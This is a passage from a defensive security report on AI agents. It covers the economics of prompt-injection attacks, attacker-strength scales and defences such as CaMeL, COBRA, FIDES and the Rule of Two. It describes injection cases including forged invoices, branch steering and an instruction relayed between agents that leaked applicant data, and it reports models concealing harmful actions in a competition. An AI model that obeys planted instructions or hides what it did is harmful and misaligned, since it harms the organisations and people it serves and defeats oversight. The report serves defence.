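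The conclusions about manual attacks are much less robust. For the payments agent, the $500 attack becomes unprofitable if the chance of success falls below 0.4%, or if the net gain falls below $50,000. For the coding agent, it becomes profitable if each machine is worth 50 cents instead of 15.

The 15 cents is the least reliable number in the three cases. It is an old price for ordinary hacked home computers, whereas software developers' machines often hold passwords for their employers' systems. Access to a hacked organisation sold for an average of $439 in early 2026. If one machine in about 880 gave an attacker such access, that alone would make the average machine worth 50 cents. Udinmwen (2026) also reports, in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software. Such a group has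 little reason to value a developer's machine at the price of a hacked home computer.

On the other hand, the number of machines could be too high. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered Cline in eight hours. At 15 cents each, a success on that scale would be worth $600 and an attempt $6 on average, so the $5 attack would barely pay.

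Retries can also change the result, because an attacker has to study the target only once. Suppose $450 of the $500 pays for studying the coding agent, and each attempt then costs $50. One attempt still loses $350 on average. Ten attempts cost $950 and have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, which makes them worth an expected $1,434. The attack becomes profitable on average from the fifth attempt.

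For the shopping assistant, it is uncertain whether an attacker could tailor the text to each shopper. An AI-written phishing email cost four cents in the 2024 trial, twice the expected gain per user, but that price is two years old. At an assumed $3 an hour for a graphics processor, 0.6 seconds of processing costs about a twentieth of a cent. Writing a separate message for each shopper may already be affordable, and the remaining obstacle is the cost of getting it to the right person.

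The total for mass attacks could be far too low as well. If the attacker refined the text on his own copy of the assistant until it worked on one user in ten, a million users would be worth $2 million to him. The company that runs the assistant should plan for a much more determined attacker than any single user needs to.

### Setting a review date

A verdict that depends on the price of AI will go out of date as that price falls. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 over three years. At that pace, a $500 model bill would fall to $5 in about six years at the slow end of the range and two years at the fast end. But their source, the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the same range for a single year. The bill would then reach $5 in about two years at the slow end and eight months at the fast end.

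The attack becomes profitable well before that. For the coding agent, the cost only has to fall below the expected gain of $150. If C is the cost today, v is the expected gain per attempt, and prices fall by a factor of f each year, the number of years left is

log(C / v) / log(f)

The table applies this to an attack that a model can already carry out for $500.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time to reach $150 | Time to reach $5 |
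|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900-fold | 2 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on hard science questions | 40-fold | 4 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest | 9-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 3.2-fold | 12 months | 3.9 years |
| Economy models, by price per token | 1.9-fold | 1.9 years | 7.3 years |

The AIME figure comes from a study cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also gives a 24.5-fold yearly fall for an easier set of mathematics problems. The last row uses Du's finding in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) that prices for economy models halved every 1.1 years.

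These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score, which is the relevant measure for an attack that an older model can already carry out. Du tracked the prices of classes of model and found no clear decline for the most advanced ones, so an attacker who always needs the latest model may save little. Epoch AI also cautions that the fastest price declines it found were recent and may not continue.

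For the coding agent, a review every three months would be reasonable, since the 40-fold rate leaves only four months. An organisation whose attackers would need a 100-fold fall in price can wait longer between reviews.

Only the model's share of the cost falls this way. If $100 of the $500 pays for human work, the model's share has to drop from $400 to $50, which takes about 11 months at the 9-fold rate. If the human share is more than $150, the attack won't pay, however cheap models become, until someone automates part of the human work, which could happen suddenly and at any time.

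### Events that should force an earlier review

Some changes can overturn the verdict overnight, so the organisation shouldn't wait for the scheduled date if any of these happens:

- The agent gets a new permission, a higher spending limit or a faster way to pay.
- It starts reading text from a new source, such as a shared folder or a plugin.
- The organisation advertises what the agent does, or a supplier names it in a case study.
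- The product gains many more customers, or the provider changes the model behind it.
- Someone publishes a working attack on the same product, or compromises a marketplace that supplies it, as happened with Cursor.
- A model learns to do part of the attack that used to need a person, particularly if criminals can download that model.
- A skilled group starts attacking similar organisations.

Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these events. The organisation will know about a new permission because it grants the permission itself, but it may not hear about a model change unless its contract requires the provider to announce it.

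### Common errors

A few months without incidents is only weak evidence that a new deployment is safe. If successful attacks happen at random and average one a year, there is a 37% chance of a year without any. Even at three a year, the chance is 5%.

The record may also be wrong, because an owner who relies on the agent's own reports could miss many successful attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in the competition, its reply met the organisers' tests for concealment about 53% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 24%.

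Another error is to confuse the attacker's gain with the victims' loss. The attacker who hijacks the coding agent makes $15,000. If cleaning each of the 100,000 machines costs $50, the victims lose $5 million. Estimating the attacker's gain helps to show whether someone will attack, but an organisation that bases its security budget on that figure will spend far too little.

Providers can underestimate the threat by applying the test to one customer at a time. If each customer is worth $5 to an attacker, the provider might conclude that nobody would bother. It should instead apply the test to the combined value of all the customers an attacker could reach with the same attack, and use that total to decide how much effort to expect.

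## Which deployments need worst-case guarantees

The profit test can clear a deployment only if its likely attackers would stop when an attack loses money. An organisation needs a worst-case guarantee against the harm it fears most if the likely attackers don't care about money, or if the deployment could do so much harm that a wrong guess about who will attack it would be a disaster.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

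The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2021) says in its guidance on threats to nuclear sites that an adversary's motive could be financial, political or ideological, or could be disgruntlement or coercion. Only the financial motive fits the profit calculation. A coerced employee carries out the attack because somebody has threatened him, even though he gains nothing from it and may go to prison.

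A thief attacks if his expected gain exceeds his cost. For a saboteur the damage is the gain, so he has nothing to sell or launder, and bank checks and a shortage of money mules don't hold him back. He only has to be able to afford the attack:

C ≤ B

where C is its cost and B is his budget. A dismissed engineer who wants to wipe his old employer's database may gladly spend $500 on it, though nobody will ever pay him a cent.

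States have large budgets, and attacks cost them less than the price of an exploit suggests. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND criticises the common practice of judging a system's safety by the price of breaking it. If an exploit for breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that uses it on 50 targets spends $10,000 on each, and a state that already owns it pays only to use it again.

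The public record is also a poor guide to what states do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An organisation that estimates its risk from public cases will therefore underestimate it, and has no good way to correct the estimate.

An insider who is allowed to use an agent doesn't need prompt injection, because he can tell the agent what to do. If he also administers the agent, he may be able to edit its list of approved recipients, and any limit he can lift alone gives no protection against him.

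Attackers without a profit motive still have to choose their targets. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run more than 100 operations a year that take the equivalent of 100 specialists working for a year, but that only a handful of operations get the largest budgets. A bakery's ordering agent is safe from such attackers because they have more valuable targets. An organisation needs to work out whether its agent offers something a state, a saboteur or an angry employee would want, even if it has little resale value.

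### Why expected loss becomes unreliable

Thieves can also do harm that far exceeds their profit, as in the example of the hijacked coding agent. Defenders should therefore decide how much to spend based on the harm rather than the thief's gain.

The usual rule for that decision compares the cost of a defence with the loss it prevents. Let q be the expected number of serious attempts per year, s the chance that each succeeds, and L the total harm from a success, including harm to other people. If a defence costs K per year and lowers the chance of success from s to s′, it is worth buying when

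q × (s − s′) × L > K

Suppose an agent controls a process at a chemical plant, and a hijacking could do $10 billion of harm. A defence that costs $2 million a year would cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 5%. The defence pays for itself if serious attempts happen more often than about once every 2,250 years.

Nobody can estimate q that precisely. The defence prevents $45 million of expected loss a year if q is one in 100, which far exceeds its cost, but only $45,000 if q is one in 100,000, which doesn't cover it. To be 95% confident from observation that the rate is below one in 2,250, an analyst would need about 6,700 plant-years without a serious attempt. Collecting those from 500 similar plants would take more than 13 years, and the attackers would have changed in the meantime.

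The result also depends on how much probability the analyst gives to an unlikely possibility. Suppose he thinks q is one in 100,000, unless a hostile state has taken an interest in such plants, in which case it is one in 100. If he gives the state's interest a 1% chance, the defence prevents about $500,000 of expected loss a year and he should reject it. At 10%, it prevents $4.5 million and he should buy it, but few analysts could justify choosing one of those percentages over the other.

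The rule works much better when losses are small. Suppose a hijacked scheduling assistant would cost its owner $20,000, and a defence with the same effect costs $50,000 a year. The defence is worth buying only if there are six or more serious attempts a year. The owner can check the logs to see whether attacks are that frequent, and a wrong estimate would cost a few thousand dollars.

An organisation may also ignore most of the harm when it decides whether to buy a defence. If the company that owns the chemical plant has $50 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, however many people the accident hurts. The defence therefore saves the company money only if it expects a serious attempt at least every 11 years. The company could rationally reject a defence that its neighbours would want it to buy, which is a reason for regulators to require it.

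### What makes a guarantee necessary

A deployment needs worst-case guarantees only if a successful attack could cause irreversible or very large harm. An organisation that can undo the harm or comfortably pay for it can learn from the attack and fix the weakness afterwards, but that isn't an option when the attack poisons a water supply.

Large harm alone doesn't settle the matter, because an organisation might have good evidence that attacks will fail or never come. Three other conditions undermine that evidence:

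- **An attacker not bound by profit** might attack however poor the financial return, so the profit test offers no reassurance. The same is true if the possible profit is enormous.
- **One success is enough** to do the full harm. When losses build up gradually, as they do in most refund fraud, the owner can notice the first few and stop the rest.
- **Retries are cheap or unseen**, so an attacker can keep trying until a small chance comes good.

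When the last two conditions both hold, an average failure rate is nearly useless. Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 unseen attempts, and the organisation wants to keep the chance of any success below 1%. If the attempts are independent, each must have less than about a one in a million chance of working. To show this by testing, the organisation would need about three million attempts as good as the attacker's, with no successes. Even the large public competition of 2025 drew only 1.8 million attempts.

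A reasonable rule is to require a guarantee when the harm is irreversible or very large and at least one of the other three conditions holds. The guarantee should cover that harm specifically, since few agents could be made safe in everything they do. The table applies this rule to six agents.

| Agent | Worst harm | Who might attack | Harm that needs a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets chemical doses at a waterworks | Injury to thousands of people | States, saboteurs, staff | Any unsafe dose |
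| Publishes software to 100,000 machines | Malicious code on all of them | States, thieves | Release of unapproved code |
| Moves an exchange's cryptocurrency | Loss of customers' deposits | Thieves, including states | Any transfer large enough to ruin the exchange |
| Works inside an AI developer's systems | Stolen model weights | States, rivals, staff | Weights leaving the system |
| Gives refunds of up to $50 | A run of false refunds | Customers, thieves | None |
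| Schedules meetings from a calendar with no sensitive entries | Missed meetings | Pranksters | None |

An agent at the waterworks that only reads sensors and drafts maintenance reports would not need a worst-case guarantee, provided that staff check its reports before acting on them. If they adjust the doses based on unchecked reports, an attacker who feeds the agent false readings can do the same harm as if the agent controlled the doses itself.

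When an agent publishes software, the number of machines running it matters less than what those machines do and how many receive a harmful update before someone withdraws it. A coding agent that publishes a game to 200 hobbyists can rely on ordinary defences, but one that publishes a component used in hospital equipment may need a worst-case guarantee even if it has only 200 users.

The cryptocurrency agent needs worst-case guarantees even though most of its attackers want money. When billions of dollars are within reach, as at Binance, a thief can justify years of preparation even with a very low chance of success. A payments agent that can send only $10,000 a day through a bank is different, because the limit caps the daily loss and the bank may recover some of it.

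Model weights are the numbers a developer sets by training a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, which a thief would not have to pay for. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. The same is true of dangerous technical knowledge that an agent can retrieve, such as unpublished details of how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

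Research ideas are harder to keep from leaking than model weights. The largest models' weights take up terabytes, and an attacker limited to one gigabyte a day would need nearly three years to remove one terabyte, while a crucial research idea fits in an email. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that internal coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal secrets to employees who aren't cleared to know them, even without an attack. The paper also suggests that an AI developer might reasonably protect its weights to a higher standard than its research ideas, which supports attaching guarantees to particular harms rather than to a whole organisation.

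Some deployments are hard to classify. If a clinic's booking agent can open patient records one at a time, an attack could badly embarrass a few patients, and the harm couldn't be undone. If the agent can also export every record at once, a single successful attack could expose 50,000 patients. The clinic could demand a guarantee against bulk export and accept ordinary defences for individual records.

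### How other fields specify the attacker

No guarantee holds against an attacker of unlimited strength, so an organisation has to specify how strong an attacker its guarantee covers. Four existing schemes offer ways to do this.

RAND sorted attacks on AI developers into five "operational capacity" classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use for research secrets. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

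| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal gangs; insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed groups |
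| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Insiders and criminal gangs belong to the same class of attackers because a strong defence against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider such as an angry researcher has far less money and skill than a gang. Each class has a matching security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for the data centres where developers build leading models.

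Industrial plants use IEC 62443, a family of control-system standards with four security levels. According to Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, level 1 covers accidents, level 2 a lone attacker with generic skills, level 3 a group with knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 a nation state with teams from several disciplines. OT Security Notes (2026), a guide to industrial security, recommends level 2 for most plants, level 3 for critical infrastructure such as water and energy, and level 4 only for targets of national importance. The guide puts disgruntled employees at level 2, well below where RAND would place them. The waterworks should follow RAND on this point if its staff can give the agent orders.

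Automation blurs the boundary between levels 2 and 3. In the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, level 2 attackers often use automated tools against many plants, while level 3 attackers are experts with tools adapted to one plant. An AI agent that studies each plant it reaches would let a level 2 attacker do level 3 work. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* argues that levels based on the attacker are also hard to compare with a company's other risks. Many companies therefore define levels by consequence, starting from a nuisance alarm. Those levels are useful for deciding whether a guarantee is necessary, but engineers still need a description of the attacker to know what the guarantee must withstand.

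American nuclear plants have the strictest of the four schemes. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat with "high assurance". NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the description after the attacks of September 11, 2001, covers several coordinated groups, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyberattacks. The public rule omits the numbers, which are in restricted documents that the commission can update as threats change.

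The NRC set the limit at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, given the weapons the law allows it. The limit does not depend on the probability of an attack or the cost of defence. Some members of the public suspected that cost was the real reason, but the NRC denied this and cited a court ruling that forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

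Attackers above that limit are largely the government's responsibility. In 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, regulators ruled that plant owners didn't have to defend against foreign military forces. AI developers and governments could divide responsibility in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies can reach the highest security levels without government help, because some of the measures involve vetting staff to government standards and shielding rooms against electronic eavesdropping.

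### Scoring an agent by the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, has the most exact scheme. Under its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. An attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out an attack that scores up to 9. Attacks that score 10 to 13 require Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

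The evaluators then certify that the product resists attackers up to a given band. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products, gives the AVA_VAN.2 assessment as an example. A product that passes this assessment resists attackers with Basic potential, and the evaluators don't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

To illustrate the method, suppose an attacker hides text in an invoice so that the payments agent from the earlier examples pays the wrong account. The first column of scores covers an expert who spends three weeks on this by hand. The second covers someone with ordinary skills who does it in a day with a powerful AI model that only selected customers can use. The third covers the case where anyone can download an equally good model.

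| Factor | Expert by hand | Restricted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (up to a day) | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) | 3 |
| Knowledge of the firm's payment rules | 3 (restricted) | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the agent | 1 (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 7 (bespoke) | 0 |
| **Total** | **14 (Moderate)** | **14 (Moderate)** | **7 (Basic)** |

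The restricted model scores 7 because evaluators count equipment as bespoke if its distribution is controlled. That cancels the savings in time and skill, so the agent appears as secure as before. Once a comparable model is available to download, the score falls by half and the attack drops two bands. Since downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by a few months, the agent might keep its Moderate score for less than a year. The score is also sensitive to judgement, since one point less would move the manual attack down a band.

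Time and expertise can contribute up to 27 of the 57 points. An attack that needed several experts for more than six months could put a product in the highest band on those two factors alone. If a model let an unskilled user do the same work in a day, their combined score would fall to zero. This case is extreme, but CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, says current models can automate penetration testing and chain vulnerabilities into complex exploits, both of which used to require specialists.

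Points for access should last longest because the defender controls access. If outsiders must sign a contract before the agent will read their invoices, a faster attacker still has to sign one. Points for knowledge may not last as long, since a model that can query the agent may be able to work out its rules.

An AI agent's score should also take reuse into account. Smartcard evaluators score the discovery of an attack and its repetition separately, then add the two scores. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that an attack can be much easier to repeat once somebody has published a script for it. For an agent with 10,000 customers, the repetition score is the better guide to most customers' risk, because the difficulty of discovery protects only the first victim. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body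 for secure chips and devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic".

Other schemes need similar corrections. *Graph of Effort* (2025) notes that the latest version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used measure of a flaw's severity, has an optional rating for whether attackers can automate an attack, but that it doesn't specifically address automation by AI. RAND's budgets may remain more useful than its headcounts, because a budget can include the cost of AI. But what each budget buys has changed. Mythos Preview produced working operating-system exploits for roughly $2,000 each, so an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for five if he could get access to such a model.

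These scores are still useful for comparing defences tested on the same day. But an organisation should base a guarantee on what the best available model can do, and record the date and the model.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act doesn't require worst-case guarantees. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a developer still has to decide which attackers to protect against.

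The Act's high-risk list includes agents that act as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, but not agents that publish software or move cryptocurrency, so an organisation can't use it as a guide to which agents need guarantees. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. An organisation that waits for the deadline would leave its agent exposed for at least another year.

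### The dispute over worst-case demands

Critics of worst-case thinking say it has no natural limit, because a planner can always imagine a stronger attacker, and each step up costs more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their two highest security levels to reshape how an AI developer works, with isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. If an organisation pays for this and no such attacker comes, it has less to spend on stopping the criminals who do attack it.

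Evidence that an attack is possible doesn't show that it is likely. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of what a model can do are weak evidence of risk on their own, because practical constraints may stop attackers from using that capability. Herley documented years of warnings about attacks that rarely happened, which gives this argument some support.

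A worst-case guarantee can be narrow. An organisation may be able to guarantee that a waterworks agent cannot set an unsafe chemical dose even when it follows an attacker's instructions, although nobody can guarantee that a language model will never follow them. The narrow guarantee can take much less work than securing everything the agent does, and it doesn't require predicting who will attack.

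Supporters of guarantees argue that attack forecasts have been wrong too often to rely on when an error could be catastrophic. Anyone who relied on the cash-out problem to rule out extortion was wrong within a few years, and a forecast made in early 2025 would have missed how soon models could build exploits. The plant calculation also shows the risk of relying on forecasts, since a guess about one state's intentions was enough to reverse the decision.

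Critics can fairly answer that guarantees need forecasts too. Somebody has to decide that the waterworks needs to withstand OC4 but not OC5, and that judgement can also go out of date. Without an estimate of probability, a terrible enough scenario would justify unlimited spending, however unlikely it was. The nuclear scheme avoids this only because the commission set a limit.

American regulators are now arguing about where that limit should be. NRC (2026) proposed in June to make security rules "responsive to credible risks", as a presidential order requires. The proposal is also meant to save about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The design basis threat would stay, but plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. With the commission's approval, they could rely entirely on the police or other off-site forces.

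In its statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists calls this a return to "dangerous complacency" and argues that police have other duties and may arrive late. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

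One part of the proposal nearly satisfies both sides. A plant would be exempt from most physical security rules if its owner can show that, even with no guards or operators responding, no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a radiation release above a set dose. The owner wouldn't have to predict whether anyone will attack, and wouldn't have to pay for guards against a harm that can't happen.

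The two sides still disagree about the dose. The UCS objects that the new standard would tolerate larger releases than the one from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. An organisation that deploys an AI agent can also set a limit that allows too much harm, even if the guarantee is technically sound. If it guarantees that no single payment will exceed $1 million, an attacker who can make 500 payments of $900,000 can still take $450 million without violating the guarantee.

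## Providing a guarantee, or making attacks unprofitable

An organisation can protect an agent by making a particular harm impossible, even when the agent obeys an attacker, or by making attacks earn too little to attract anyone who wants money. If one successful attack would be irreversible or ruinous, the organisation has to make the harm impossible. In most other cases, lowering the attacker's earnings is enough and usually restricts the agent less. The organisation can use both approaches for the payments agent from the earlier calculation.

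### What a guarantee can state

A guarantee for the payments agent might read: "No text from outside the company can cause a payment to a recipient whom the finance staff have not approved." This covers one harm, even if the attacker controls every email, invoice and web page the agent reads. It holds only if the attacker cannot edit the list of approved recipients or take over a finance employee's account, and the agent has no other way to move money. The organisation should write these assumptions down beside the guarantee.

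Ordinary code enforces the limit, as it does with the email assistant's list of permitted recipients. The code compares the account number with the approved list and blocks payment to any account not on it, even if the agent has obeyed an attacker.

Other harms remain possible, such as paying an approved supplier twice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

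### Why training and filters cannot support a guarantee

Training a model to resist injections and filtering what it reads both lower the share of attacks that succeed. Testing can't show that either defense lowers it to zero, because attackers can word an attack in endless ways and a test covers only some of them.

Even a perfect test score does not guarantee that an agent will resist attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 injection tests on a group of agents that used GPT-5.5 with no added defence. None succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, at which an attacker would need about 173 independent attempts for an even chance of success. The result also applies only to attacks like those tested, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger, adaptive attacks.

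Filters that use language models have the same weakness as the models they protect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a filter makes the attacker deceive two systems instead of one, which is harder but not impossible. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

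### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, can support a guarantee. It uses two language models. The privileged model is given the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never receives emails, web pages or anything else the tools return. A quarantined model reads that material and extracts what the program needs, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the organisation's policies before each use of a tool.

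Suppose a finance manager asks the payments agent to pay the invoice that Acme, a supplier, emailed this morning, and to let Acme know. The privileged model might write:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Acme")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
send_email(to=supplier_record("Acme").email, body="We have paid your invoice.")
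```

Suppose the email is a forgery that contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger and send money to the attacker's account.

The instruction to forward the inbox fails because the program has no step that forwards anything and the quarantined model has no tool for doing it.

The account number is more dangerous. The quarantined model may return the attacker's number, and the program will pass it to the payment step. But the interpreter has recorded that the number came from an email. If policy allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager to decide.

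Without that policy, the attacker gets paid even though the program runs as planned. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner prevents that text from changing which actions the agent can take or their order, a property called control-flow integrity. Protecting the details of each action, such as the account number, also requires someone to write policies.

Even with the policy, a forged email could raise the amount the company pays the real Acme. Another rule could compare the amount with the purchase order. The confirmation email is safe because its address comes from the supplier record and its text comes from the privileged model.

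### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The privileged model has to plan for results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent that finds two invoices from Acme can stop and look for the right one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already handles that case.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the agents committed to a plan too early. The researchers set no policies on data, so a company that adds them could see more tasks fail.

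The tradeoff is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to allow for far more situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on an older benchmark of email, banking and similar tasks. The paper's version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

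### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

Attackers can also exploit a plan with many branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent will click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker needs no malicious instructions, only false information that triggers a branch already in the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that separated planning from reading but had no policies on data. The paper's own design, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use, then checks the agent's outgoing web requests and tool calls against those limits. No attack in the benchmark succeeded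 against it. With Sonnet-5, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent, or about a quarter fewer.

COBRA's protection depends on how much information it has about a website. In another test it had only a list of permitted sites, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. They all failed once COBRA also had a list of the operations each site offers. It still can't enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the agent's request. It also can't check the meaning of free text, and it can't control programs that don't use the channels it monitors.

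CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a coworker on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinating agent kept the hidden instruction from its planner but included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

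The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. Across five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. An organisation should therefore ask whether a guarantee covers the whole system or only each agent in it.

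*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's record of where data came from can be wrong too, contrary to the Frontier Model Forum's claim that the record is always exact. Suppose a program begins by marking an invoice as routine and changes the mark only if an email describes the invoice as urgent. If the email doesn't, CaMeL still treats the mark as trusted, even though its value depended on the email. One such error reveals very little, but CaMeL can rerun a failed program, and repeated runs can reveal more. Better tracking could fix this without changing the design.

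### Simpler design patterns

Many agents don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list, if he can write the request |
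| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads; the planner handles the results without seeing them | Tamper with those results |
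| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Tamper with the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

A company could use map-reduce to find this month's invoices in a folder. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the batch, but can't use it to make the agent open other files or send them to a stranger.

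The patterns limit agents in different ways. An agent that queries a database under the plan-then-execute pattern can't look at the results and decide to run another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the emails it reads should rarely determine which actions it takes. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on a benchmark that covers email and calendars as well as banking and travel. Agents completed substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL, although the drop was smaller for the strongest models.

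Microsoft has put some of these ideas into FIDES, an experimental part of its software for building agents, which it released in May and describes in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the most restrictive of their labels. Suppose a malicious bug report tells an agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but blocks the comment, because the agent now holds private data and the comment would be public.

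Labels can also list the people allowed to see something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant has read one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply that draws on both, so the assistant can't on its own send it to Marco. This would prevent a leak even if no attacker were involved.

FIDES depends on developers labelling their tools correctly. It treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can remove the protection without warning. It can also be too strict, because one untrusted message makes the rest of the agent's run untrusted unless the developer removes it.

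### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that an organisation can apply without redesigning its agent. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that change things without sending data out. The payments agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, can access the company's bank account and moves money.

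Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Microsoft's labels can automate a similar switch. An experimental version of GitHub's Copilot coding agent tracks what it has read, and its policies are meant to stop it from posting publicly once it has read both untrusted text and private code. The agent can still work uninterrupted if its projects are all public or all private. The experiment so far covers only some of GitHub's tools.

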